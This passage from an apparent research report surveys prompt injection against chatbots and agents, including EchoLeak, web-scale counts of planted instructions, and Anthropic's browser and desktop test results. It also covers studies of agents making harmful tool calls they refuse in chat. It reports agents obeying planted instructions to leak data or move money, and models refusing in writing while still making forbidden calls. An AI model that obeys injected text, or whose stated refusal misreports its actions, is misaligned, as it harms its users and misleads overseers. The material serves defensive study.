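Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed such text when the text reached it indirectly. The check on typed messages evidently didn't cover the web pages the model read. Bing Chat still erased an answer partway through if the answer clearly broke the rules, but the model stayed in the same role for later questions.

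The attacker didn't have to plan much either. In one test, the planted text gave Bing Chat only the goal of learning the user's real name without arousing suspicion. A researcher played a journalist asking about the weather, and the chatbot steered the conversation from tomorrow's plans to the journalist's job and pen name.

In the test applications, a planted email made the assistant forward its text to contacts in the address book, so an attack could spread from one assistant to the next. Another planted instruction survived a reset because the assistant had saved it in its notes and later reread them.

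GitHub Copilot was harder to influence. Text in a software package could change the code Copilot suggested, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger applications. A package's author can already run code on the computer of anyone who installs the package, so planted text probably added less danger in Copilot than in an email assistant. These were all demonstrations, so they showed that the attacks could work but not how often they would.

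By the end of 2023 any developer could build something like Greshake's test applications, because OpenAI's Assistants API let GPT-4 search uploaded documents and call tools. Pelrine and colleagues uploaded the Wikipedia article on Hillary Clinton with an added instruction to present her in a bad light. When a user asked for a summary, the assistant wrote a critical one, though the article was otherwise neutral, and invented a claim that her religious views had met with scepticism. The instruction worked anywhere in the file, but only if the assistant retrieved the passage containing it, so questions about other parts of the article did not trigger it.

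A second file contained an instruction to move money. The researchers had given the assistant a function that could transfer any amount to any account, and the assistant called that function when the user asked only for a summary of the file. When users asked in chat for function calls that looked harmful, GPT-4 sometimes refused, although the researchers found it easy to persuade.

Pelrine's team also studied how a user could attack a developer. Their assistant for an invented food delivery service showed anyone who asked the full list of its functions and the inputs they took, and it called them with whatever values the user supplied. It also proposed and attempted an attack on one of its own functions. The team advised developers to be as careful with functions that GPT-4 can call as with any interface open to the public. They also tried to jailbreak GPT-4 through documents and function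 results, in case it gave such text more authority than the user's words, but this failed.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The food delivery assistant attempted SQL injection, an attack that is decades older than language models and looks very similar to prompt injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and a careless program pastes whatever the customer types into each command. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can extend the command, and the database runs the addition because nothing in the command marks those words as customer input. In the worst case, the attacker can read or change everything in the database.

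Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything in the placeholder as a name to look up, even if it looks like SQL.

A language model has no such gap. It receives the developer's instructions s, the user's request u and the retrieved text d as one sequence of tokens, and from all of them together it computes

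p(next token | s, u, d).

Developers can mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give some parts priority. But the model learns to follow these markers in much the same way as it learns to refuse harmful requests, and nothing in its computation forces it to.

In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that people with web security experience assumed the two problems were alike, and he worried that this assumption would undermine their defences.

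He accepts that detection, markers and training can make attacks harder, but sees them all as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program with broad permissions that gets tricked into using them for someone with fewer. Dana's assistant is an example. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do. He suggests that a language model may not belong in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

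The argument is strongest when it is about guarantees. A parameterised query stops every attempt to inject SQL through its parameters, while a model that ignores 99% of planted instructions still follows some, and an attacker can easily send many emails. This doesn't mean that all models are equally easy to fool, or that making them harder to fool is wasted effort.

David C does fear that one part of the database history could repeat itself, with a wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the risk. Habits improved only after a decade of breaches.

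### EchoLeak and other flaws in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal confidential information by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, data could leave the company unnoticed. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

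*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the defences Microsoft already had: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers and limits on where the display could load content from. Aim Labs got past all three. The classifier was meant to catch text that looked like an attack, so it missed the email, which resembled ordinary business correspondence.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had started fixing it by April and finished in May. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both made the flaw public on 11 June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classed it as critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

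Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in commercial use. The only people publicly known to have extracted data this way are the researchers who found the flaw, and nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft stated that attackers had not exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. That assurance depends on Microsoft's own records, because victims would have noticed little.

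Willison (2025) found this less novel because he had seen the same pattern in a dozen products. He blames a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: the system can read private data, takes in text from unvetted people, and can send information out.

The repairs fit his account. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly let companies keep external messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Removing links and images makes it harder to get data out. Excluding external messages keeps strangers' text away from the model, but its answers may then miss something relevant. Neither change requires the model to get better at recognising planted instructions.

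More flaws in the same product followed in 2026. Microsoft described one, in wording close to its description of EchoLeak, as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information. It listed another in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Microsoft had fully dealt with both on its side and published the notices for transparency. Command injection is a broad category, so these flaws may not have involved planted text.

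Independent researchers kept finding weaknesses in other companies' agents. In July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026). One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another poisoned an agent's memory, exploiting a weakness that Greshake's team had demonstrated with stored notes three years earlier.

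### What people have planted on the web

Security researchers produced all of these attacks, and they had reason to look for the worst case. Two teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for instructions that other people had planted.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's archive, for nearly 4,000 known phrases. The researchers then manually removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the subject, leaving 9,676 pages containing instructions to AI systems, or about eight in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The table sorts them by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

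| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil or disrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

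Nearly four fifths of the instructions came from the sites' own operators. Many operators seem to have been annoyed by programs that copy their pages, and the most common instruction was to return random numbers. In 48 cases the text promoted a job candidate, as in David C's example of an applicant who hides a note in a CV for the software that screens it. Only 13 instructions were meant to extract information, and nine of them sought only the developer's standing instructions to the model.

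The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Because the instructions were mostly crude and the task was summarising, these rates are a poor guide to what a carefully written instruction could do to an agent that can send email or spend money.

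Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each for known patterns, had its Gemini model classify the results, and checked them by hand. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to keep AI systems away, or guidance on how to summarise the page. A few aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks of the kind researchers had already published.

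Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't say how many pages that was, so the increase could be very small in absolute terms. Google expects attacks to become more common, partly because agents can now do more, which makes them better targets, and because criminals can use their own agents to make attacks cheaper.

Both searches would miss an attack like EchoLeak. They looked for known phrases, which a well-disguised instruction would avoid, and they covered public pages, while EchoLeak arrived in a private inbox. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. The two studies are good evidence that serious attempts at theft were rare on ordinary web pages up to early 2026, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks on companies.

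Signs of criminal interest became clearer that summer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a July report by the security company Zscaler, which found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection against agents. Hidden text meant to trigger payments is much harder to explain as a prank than most of what Google found, but it shows only what its author wanted, not how many agents paid.

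The largest recent theft to involve an AI tool probably did not use prompt injection. On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's incident report, which traces part of the attack to an engineer who downloaded malware during a sham recruitment process. The attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. The article mentions no planted text. Attackers who control an employee's computer may be able to use such a tool just as the employee would, without prompt injection.

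## Harmful requests refused in chat but carried out by agents

An attacker who plants instructions in an email needs the model to treat them as its user's, but a malicious user can make a harmful request directly. In chat, refusal training works best against such undisguised requests. Yet a model with tools will sometimes carry out a task it would have refused in chat, even without a jailbreak.

### Declining to write and declining to act

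A tool call is also text that the model writes. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, describing each tool and the inputs it needs. The model can then reply in words or write a call in a fixed format, such as the name of a record-search tool and a patient's number, and the software runs the call. Whether the model answers, refuses or acts, it is continuing the same sequence of tokens, and training determines which is likely in a given situation.

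Refusal training mostly covers one situation, a harmful request in a conversation, and teaches the model to respond with words of refusal. Developers teach tool use with other examples, in which a request that fits a tool usually leads to a call. If few examples combine a harmful request with a suitable tool, the model has learned two habits that conflict when a user presents that combination. Refusal training raises

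p(refusal | request),

but what an agent does depends on

p(call | request, tools),

and raising the first need not lower the second. Researchers call this kind of failure mismatched generalisation.

Harm can also be harder to recognise in actions than in words. A threatening letter contains threats, but an agent that harasses a customer may only need to open a page, fill in a form and press a button, as it does in many harmless tasks. A model can even refuse in text and make the harmful tool call in the same response, and the software normally runs the call regardless of the text.

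### The first tests

Researchers began measuring the gap between chat and agents in 2024 with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for agents that operate a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% when the user directly asked a browser agent built on it. In another team's tests, a model refused every malicious task on its own, but a web agent built on it failed to refuse 46.6% of them.

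AgentHarm, also from 2024, gave agents harmful tasks that required a series of calls to artificial tools. Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% without any jailbreak. The score measures how far agents get with harmful tasks, so it isn't comparable with BrowserART's percentages, and it doesn't show how the same model would have responded in chat.

In *SAFEARENA* (March 2025), Tur, Meade and colleagues tested agents on working imitations of real websites: a forum, a shop, a code-sharing platform and a system for managing a shop. They gave agents 250 harmful tasks and 250 harmless ones that needed similar skills. GPT-4o attempted 68.7% of the harmful tasks instead of refusing, and completed 34.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 36.0%. Tur's team noted that safety training may have included few web pages or screenshots.

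The harmless tasks help to separate caution from incompetence. Let R be 1 for a completed task and 0 for any other, and let each harmless task S_i have a harmful twin H_i. The benchmark's safety score is

1 − Σ R(S_i) · R(H_i) / Σ R(S_i).

The score uses only the pairs in which the agent completed the harmless task, so an agent doesn't look safe merely because it can't use the website.

Some of the harmful tasks are poor tests of refusal, though. In one, the user asks for the price range of psychedelics in the shop, which does little harm by itself. In another, the agent is told to add a women's "mood regulation and hygiene" kit to the shop's stock, which has no obvious harm. In others, the user supplies a complete hateful comment for the agent to post. An assistant should decline those, but the agent adds little to what the user could do alone. GPT-4o's 34.7% therefore probably overstates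 how often it did something seriously harmful.

### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model refused a request in its final message but still attempted the forbidden action through tool calls. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with mock tools for work in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In one version of the test, standing instructions told the model to check that every action was authorised, but 219 of roughly 4,500 runs still combined a refusal with a forbidden call. Every model produced some of these runs.

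When the standing instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but still made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its written refusals. In some runs, GPT-5.2 redacted personal data in its written answer but included the same data in a tool call. Nearly half of the 219 cases came from legal tasks, although models made fewer forbidden calls there than in most other fields. Cartagena and Teixeira think that language about privilege and confidentiality reliably triggers a written refusal but doesn't affect the tool call.

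Some of the 219 cases are less serious than they sound. The researchers scored the message after the last tool call, so a model may have fetched a file, seen what was in it and then declined to send it. That is still a failure, but a smaller one than sending the file. Most of the scenarios used jailbreak techniques, so the study is weaker evidence about users who make harmful requests openly.

The differences between models mostly reflect how often each one uses tools. With neutral instructions, Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Sonnet made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

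### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat with tool use more directly. It used 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and 384 harmless ones. Each request had three versions: one for chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under added pressure, such as jailbreak-style framing. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data or left out a required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's runs on harmless requests, so false alarms can't explain much of the result.

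Their main measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat. If T_R is the set of those requests, the measure for tool version m is

Δ_m = |{t ∈ T_R : the model makes an unsafe call for t in version m}| / |T_R|.

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe tool call for 150 of those 289, or 52%. The measure leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat, so a model that refuses few requests in chat doesn't get a high figure for that reason alone.

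The table gives the results for all five models, whose weights are public. The last two columns show Δ_m.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests, ordinary wording | Unsafe call, all requests, under pressure | Unsafe call after chat refusal, ordinary wording | Unsafe call after chat refusal, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
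| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen then made unsafe calls for more than twice as many of them. Someone choosing between the two by their chat results would not have known about this difference. Pressure made Qwen and Mistral worse but hardly changed the other three models, so most of the gap was already there with ordinary wording.

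Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but this is weak evidence of safety. Every one of those calls was unsafe, and the model also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the tool calls made in response to harmful requests with ordinary wording were unsafe.

Safety reminders in the standing instructions helped every model, but some much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A developer can easily add such a reminder, but would have to test it on the particular model to know how much it helps.

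Wording may account for some of the gap, because the tool versions of each request named particular tools and the chat versions didn't. Some chat refusals may also have meant only that the model couldn't do the task. One chat request was to fetch a student's academic history and email it, which a model without tools can't do. Llama replied only that it couldn't fulfil the request, which was counted as a refusal, while Gemma explicitly refused on ethical and legal grounds. If many of the chat refusals were like Llama's, the models were less cautious in chat than the table suggests.

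Nobody ran the calls either, and a real system would probably have returned nothing for some of the logged examples, because the model invented a record number or left a placeholder where a client's number should have been. Still, the logs include plain contradictions, such as a response in which Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not execute it, but also included a call for that search.

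### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. For each request, they measured the strength of a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusals in chat. The pattern was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models and barely changed in the fifth, Llama. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. In a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the run with the unsafe call would have the weaker pattern 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

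If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it to its chat level should prevent them. Doing so stopped only 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It stopped 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls in that test. Most of the improvement came from models not using a tool at all. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than whether it chooses a safe action.

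Even that is uncertain. Further checks on Qwen and Gemma cast doubt on whether the signal drives refusals in chat. Llama made unsafe calls for 29% of harmful requests in the main results but for 61% in this test before the signal was restored, so its figures are hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that refusal may not depend on a single signal and could involve several kinds of activity in different parts of the model. That would fit Hahm's tests, in which fine-tuned agents still detected the harm in tasks they went on to carry out.

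### Claude in coding and computer use

The models in *Behavior Beyond Text* are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, but Anthropic has seen a similar gap in its own leading models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both more susceptible to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes the company as finding some of this misuse "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

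The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in computer use and in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those that could serve either attack or defence) at the highest rate. The two results may well have a common cause, since a model less inclined to refuse will turn down fewer legitimate requests as well as fewer malicious ones.

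On the company's standard safety tests, Opus 5.5 was broadly comparable to Opus 5, though slightly worse at handling single harmful messages. It ranked last at refusing malicious requests as an agent, which those tests would not have shown. The ranking doesn't show how far behind the other models it was.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model more favourably. It reports the best scores so far on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, and says the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside the limits it has been given. These results are compatible with the system card, because an overall score can rise while one kind of behaviour gets worse, and a model that stays within its user's limits can still help a user with bad intentions.

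### From an unsafe call to actual harm

Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model's own willingness to help. In production, a filter might block the same malicious requests. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the API without them, although it tested this in conversations rather than agent tasks.

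Limits on an agent's tools can prevent harm the model would otherwise cause. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With neutral instructions, this reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came from the software and would disappear without it.

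Testing the bare model may therefore overstate the danger of a well-protected product, but can also understate that of a badly designed one. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with planted instructions, changing only the agent software around it. The attack succeeded in 40.0% to 48.6% of test cases, depending on the software. The objection about missing safeguards also has little force for open-weight models, such as the five that Gupta's team tested, because anyone can download them and run them with no filter.

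An agent that accepts a harmful task may still fail to complete it, as GPT-4o did about half the time on the SafeArena websites. Refusal rates don't measure these failures. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, gave authorised security tasks to the standard Gemma 4 31B and to a version that others had modified to refuse less. Neither version refused any task, but the standard one succeeded in 0.7% of runs and the modified one in 14.0%. The modified version also did better on ordinary coding tasks, so the difference can't be attributed simply to less caution about security. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the standard version succeeded more often, in 5.3% of runs against 2.0% for the modified one.

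An agent's lack of skill protects people only until models improve. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 migrated 680,000 lines of code for an early tester in under a day, work that Anthropic says would have taken a team of engineers weeks. An agent that skilled is far more likely to finish a harmful task it agrees to do.

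## Browser and computer-using agents

Skilled agents also attract outsiders who want to turn them against their users. Agents that operate a browser or computer are especially exposed because they read whatever is on the screen and can do much of what their user can do. Anthropic has repeatedly tested its models for this weakness since 2025, and its results are the best evidence so far that a developer can fix such a weakness.

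### How an agent works through a screen

A browser agent works in a loop. Its software gives the model the user's request and a view of the current page, which may be a screenshot or the text and structure behind the page. The model replies with an action, such as a click or some typing, and the software carries it out and returns a view of the result. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished. A computer-using agent does the same with the whole desktop, moving the pointer and typing into any program.

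Let s be the developer's standing instructions, u the user's request, o_1, o_2 and so on the screens so far, and a_1, a_2 and so on the actions. The model chooses its next action from

p(a_t | s, u, o_1, a_1, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t).

Every step adds another screen to the model's input, where it stays unless the software removes it. Text planted on the second page can therefore still influence a click on the tenth.

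In a November 2025 post, Anthropic gave two reasons why browsers make prompt injection more dangerous. Every page, embedded document, advertisement and script the agent loads could carry an instruction. The agent can also take many actions, including opening addresses, filling in forms and downloading files, and an attacker who gains influence over it can use any of them.

When a browser agent reads a page's text, it can take in text that a person looking at the page would never see. Screenshots can contain an altered image or a misleading button, which a text filter would miss. Anthropic's browser classifiers check for all of these.

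Actions on a screen are also harder to restrict than calls to a specialised tool. If an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, the developer can limit who receives it. A click is the same call whether it closes an advertisement or confirms a payment, so the software has to determine what the click would do on that page.

### Results on three surfaces

In August 2025 Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. In the company's tests at the time, 23.6% of attacks succeeded when the extension had no safeguards. Later system cards report coding, desktop and browser tests separately. The table combines figures from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026).

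| Model | Surface | Attempts that worked, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that worked, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser (older test) | 0.29% | 2.1% | 0.08% (no thinking) | 0.8% (no thinking) |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding (stronger attacker) | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |
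| Opus 4.8 | Desktop | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser (harder test) | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5 | Coding (as for Opus 4.8) | 0.56% | 32.5% | 0.18% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5 | Desktop | 0.54% | 7.1% | 0.25% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser (as for Opus 4.8) | 3.70% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |

A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt worked. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding or desktop scenario and ten at each browser scenario. Except where marked, the models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before acting.

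Opus 4.6's vulnerability to attack depended heavily on where it was used. In the coding test, no attack worked, even after 200 attempts. On a desktop, more than one in six attempts worked, and within 200 attempts at least one attack succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. A company that had seen only the coding result could not have predicted this vulnerability on a desktop.

Thinking has no consistent effect on resistance to attacks. Without thinking, attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.4% of the time in coding and 17.8% in the browser. Turning thinking on lowered the rate in coding but raised it in the browser.

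### Why the figures don't make a trend line

Anthropic made its browser test harder between February and May 2026, so the roughly hundredfold increase in the table's attack success rates does not show that Claude became easier to attack. Because attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in the previous version of the test, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks on more complex websites and built 129 scenarios from what they found.

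The coding test changed for the same reason. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures, made by the security company Gray Swan. The standard version found no successful attack on the latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger one against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. The zero for Opus 4.6 in February therefore reflects the limits of the attacker used that month as well as the strength of the model.

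In the desktop test, Anthropic ran two attackers against the same model, which shows directly how much the attacker matters. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the older attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and the newer one in 20.0%.

Changing the test can raise the measured attack success rate for one model and lower it for another. In November 2025, browser attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. In February's test, the rate was between 16% and 21% for Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether it used extended thinking, and between 5% and 7% for Opus 4.5. The pilot's 23.6% came from yet another test, so it would be wrong to treat the difference between that figure and Opus 5's zero as a trend. Readers could easily make this mistake because all the figures come from Anthropic and have the same name.

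### The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

One sound comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without safeguards. The July card repeats May's scores for Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces, so both models evidently faced the same tests, and the improvement is in the model itself. Per attempt, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 about a thirteenth as often as against Opus 4.8 in coding and on the desktop, and about a ninth as often in the browser. The number of browser scenarios broken fell from 81 to 11 out of 129.

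Anthropic's training method, described in the November 2025 post, shows the model simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewards it for recognising and refusing them, even when they seem urgent or official. The method resembles refusal training, but its examples come from the browser setting that needed protection. Anthropic kept the 129 browser scenarios out of training, so Opus 5 cannot simply have memorised them.

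The browser test still has a weakness, because the red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then reused them on other models. An attacker working directly against Opus 5 might find better ones, and in July Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty for that model. But the attacks still worked against a model newer than Opus 4.7, breaking 71 of the 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5.

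Mythos 5's result also suggests that more capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded. The rate was 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

Progress between versions was uneven too. On the desktop, attack attempts succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 but 7.14% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was less robust overall, but said it was less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack and interrupt legitimate work. For coding with safeguards, where Opus 4.8 was also slightly less robust, the company argued that the newer model struck a better balance.

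### Checking what comes in and what goes out

The safeguards work separately from the model's own decisions. Probes of the model's internal activity check each page or tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, users can also turn on auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack must get past both checks.

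Two checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their errors were independent. The errors may not be fully independent, because an instruction that looks like ordinary business might lead to an action that looks ordinary too. But the checks examine different things, so a disguise that gets past one won't necessarily get past the other.

In the browser, the safeguards that Anthropic tested in May cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. With auto mode, tested in July, the rate fell to 0.08%, or one success in about 1,290 attempts. No attack worked against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with auto mode on. For Mythos 5, nearly all the protection came from the safeguards.

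The safeguards helped much less on the desktop. For Opus 4.8, they cut the attack success rate per attempt only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight, because one scenario that had survived 200 attempts without safeguards was broken once with them. With only 14 scenarios, a single success can move the share of broken scenarios by seven points, so the increase isn't meaningful, but there is also no sign that the safeguards protected more scenarios. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that safeguards are a deployment-level patch and doubts that they close the gap left by a less robust model. That objection is fair for the desktop, but in the browser the safeguards did close the gap, at least against these attacks.

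This kind of patch also protects only the products that include it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out that the 0.5% applies to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, while developers who use the model through its API don't get those safeguards. The 31.5% figure is therefore the better starting estimate for a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8.

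### What repeated attempts show about uneven scenarios

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported Gray Swan's results for that model in late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K with p = 0.047, would give

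1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

The prediction is fairly close for ten attempts but 36 percentage points too high for 100. All 100 attempts failed in well over a third of the scenarios, whereas the prediction implied that this would happen in almost none.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If each attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, the measured rate after K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K over all the scenarios. Early successes come mostly from the most vulnerable scenarios. Further attempts at those add nothing to the count once one has succeeded, and attempts at the others still mostly fail, so the average rises more slowly than it would if all the scenarios were equally vulnerable.

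The published figures fit well with a simple mixture in which attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The expected success rates are then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Other mixtures would fit too, and a shortfall could also arise if the attacker kept trying variations on an idea that had already failed, so it can't be proved from these three numbers that any scenario is completely safe.

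In this mixture, at least one of ten attempts at a weak scenario would succeed 54% of the time, and every attempt at a strong one would fail, so the overall 34% describes neither group. A developer would learn more from a list of the weak scenarios than from the average, and a customer would want to know which group their own use resembles.

Opus 5's vulnerability in the desktop tests was uneven across scenarios. With extended thinking and no safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 15 successes would have been spread over about nine of them. Anthropic tested four set-ups, with and without thinking and with and without probes, and in each one attacks succeeded in exactly one scenario.

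The 63% figure is out of date because Gray Swan and Anthropic later corrected mistakes in the benchmark's grading. Anthropic's February card gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% after 100 attempts, without extended thinking and counting only instructions planted by third parties. The original figures are still useful for showing how an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, but they probably overstate how easily outsiders could hijack Opus 4.5.

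### Newer models and a new weakness

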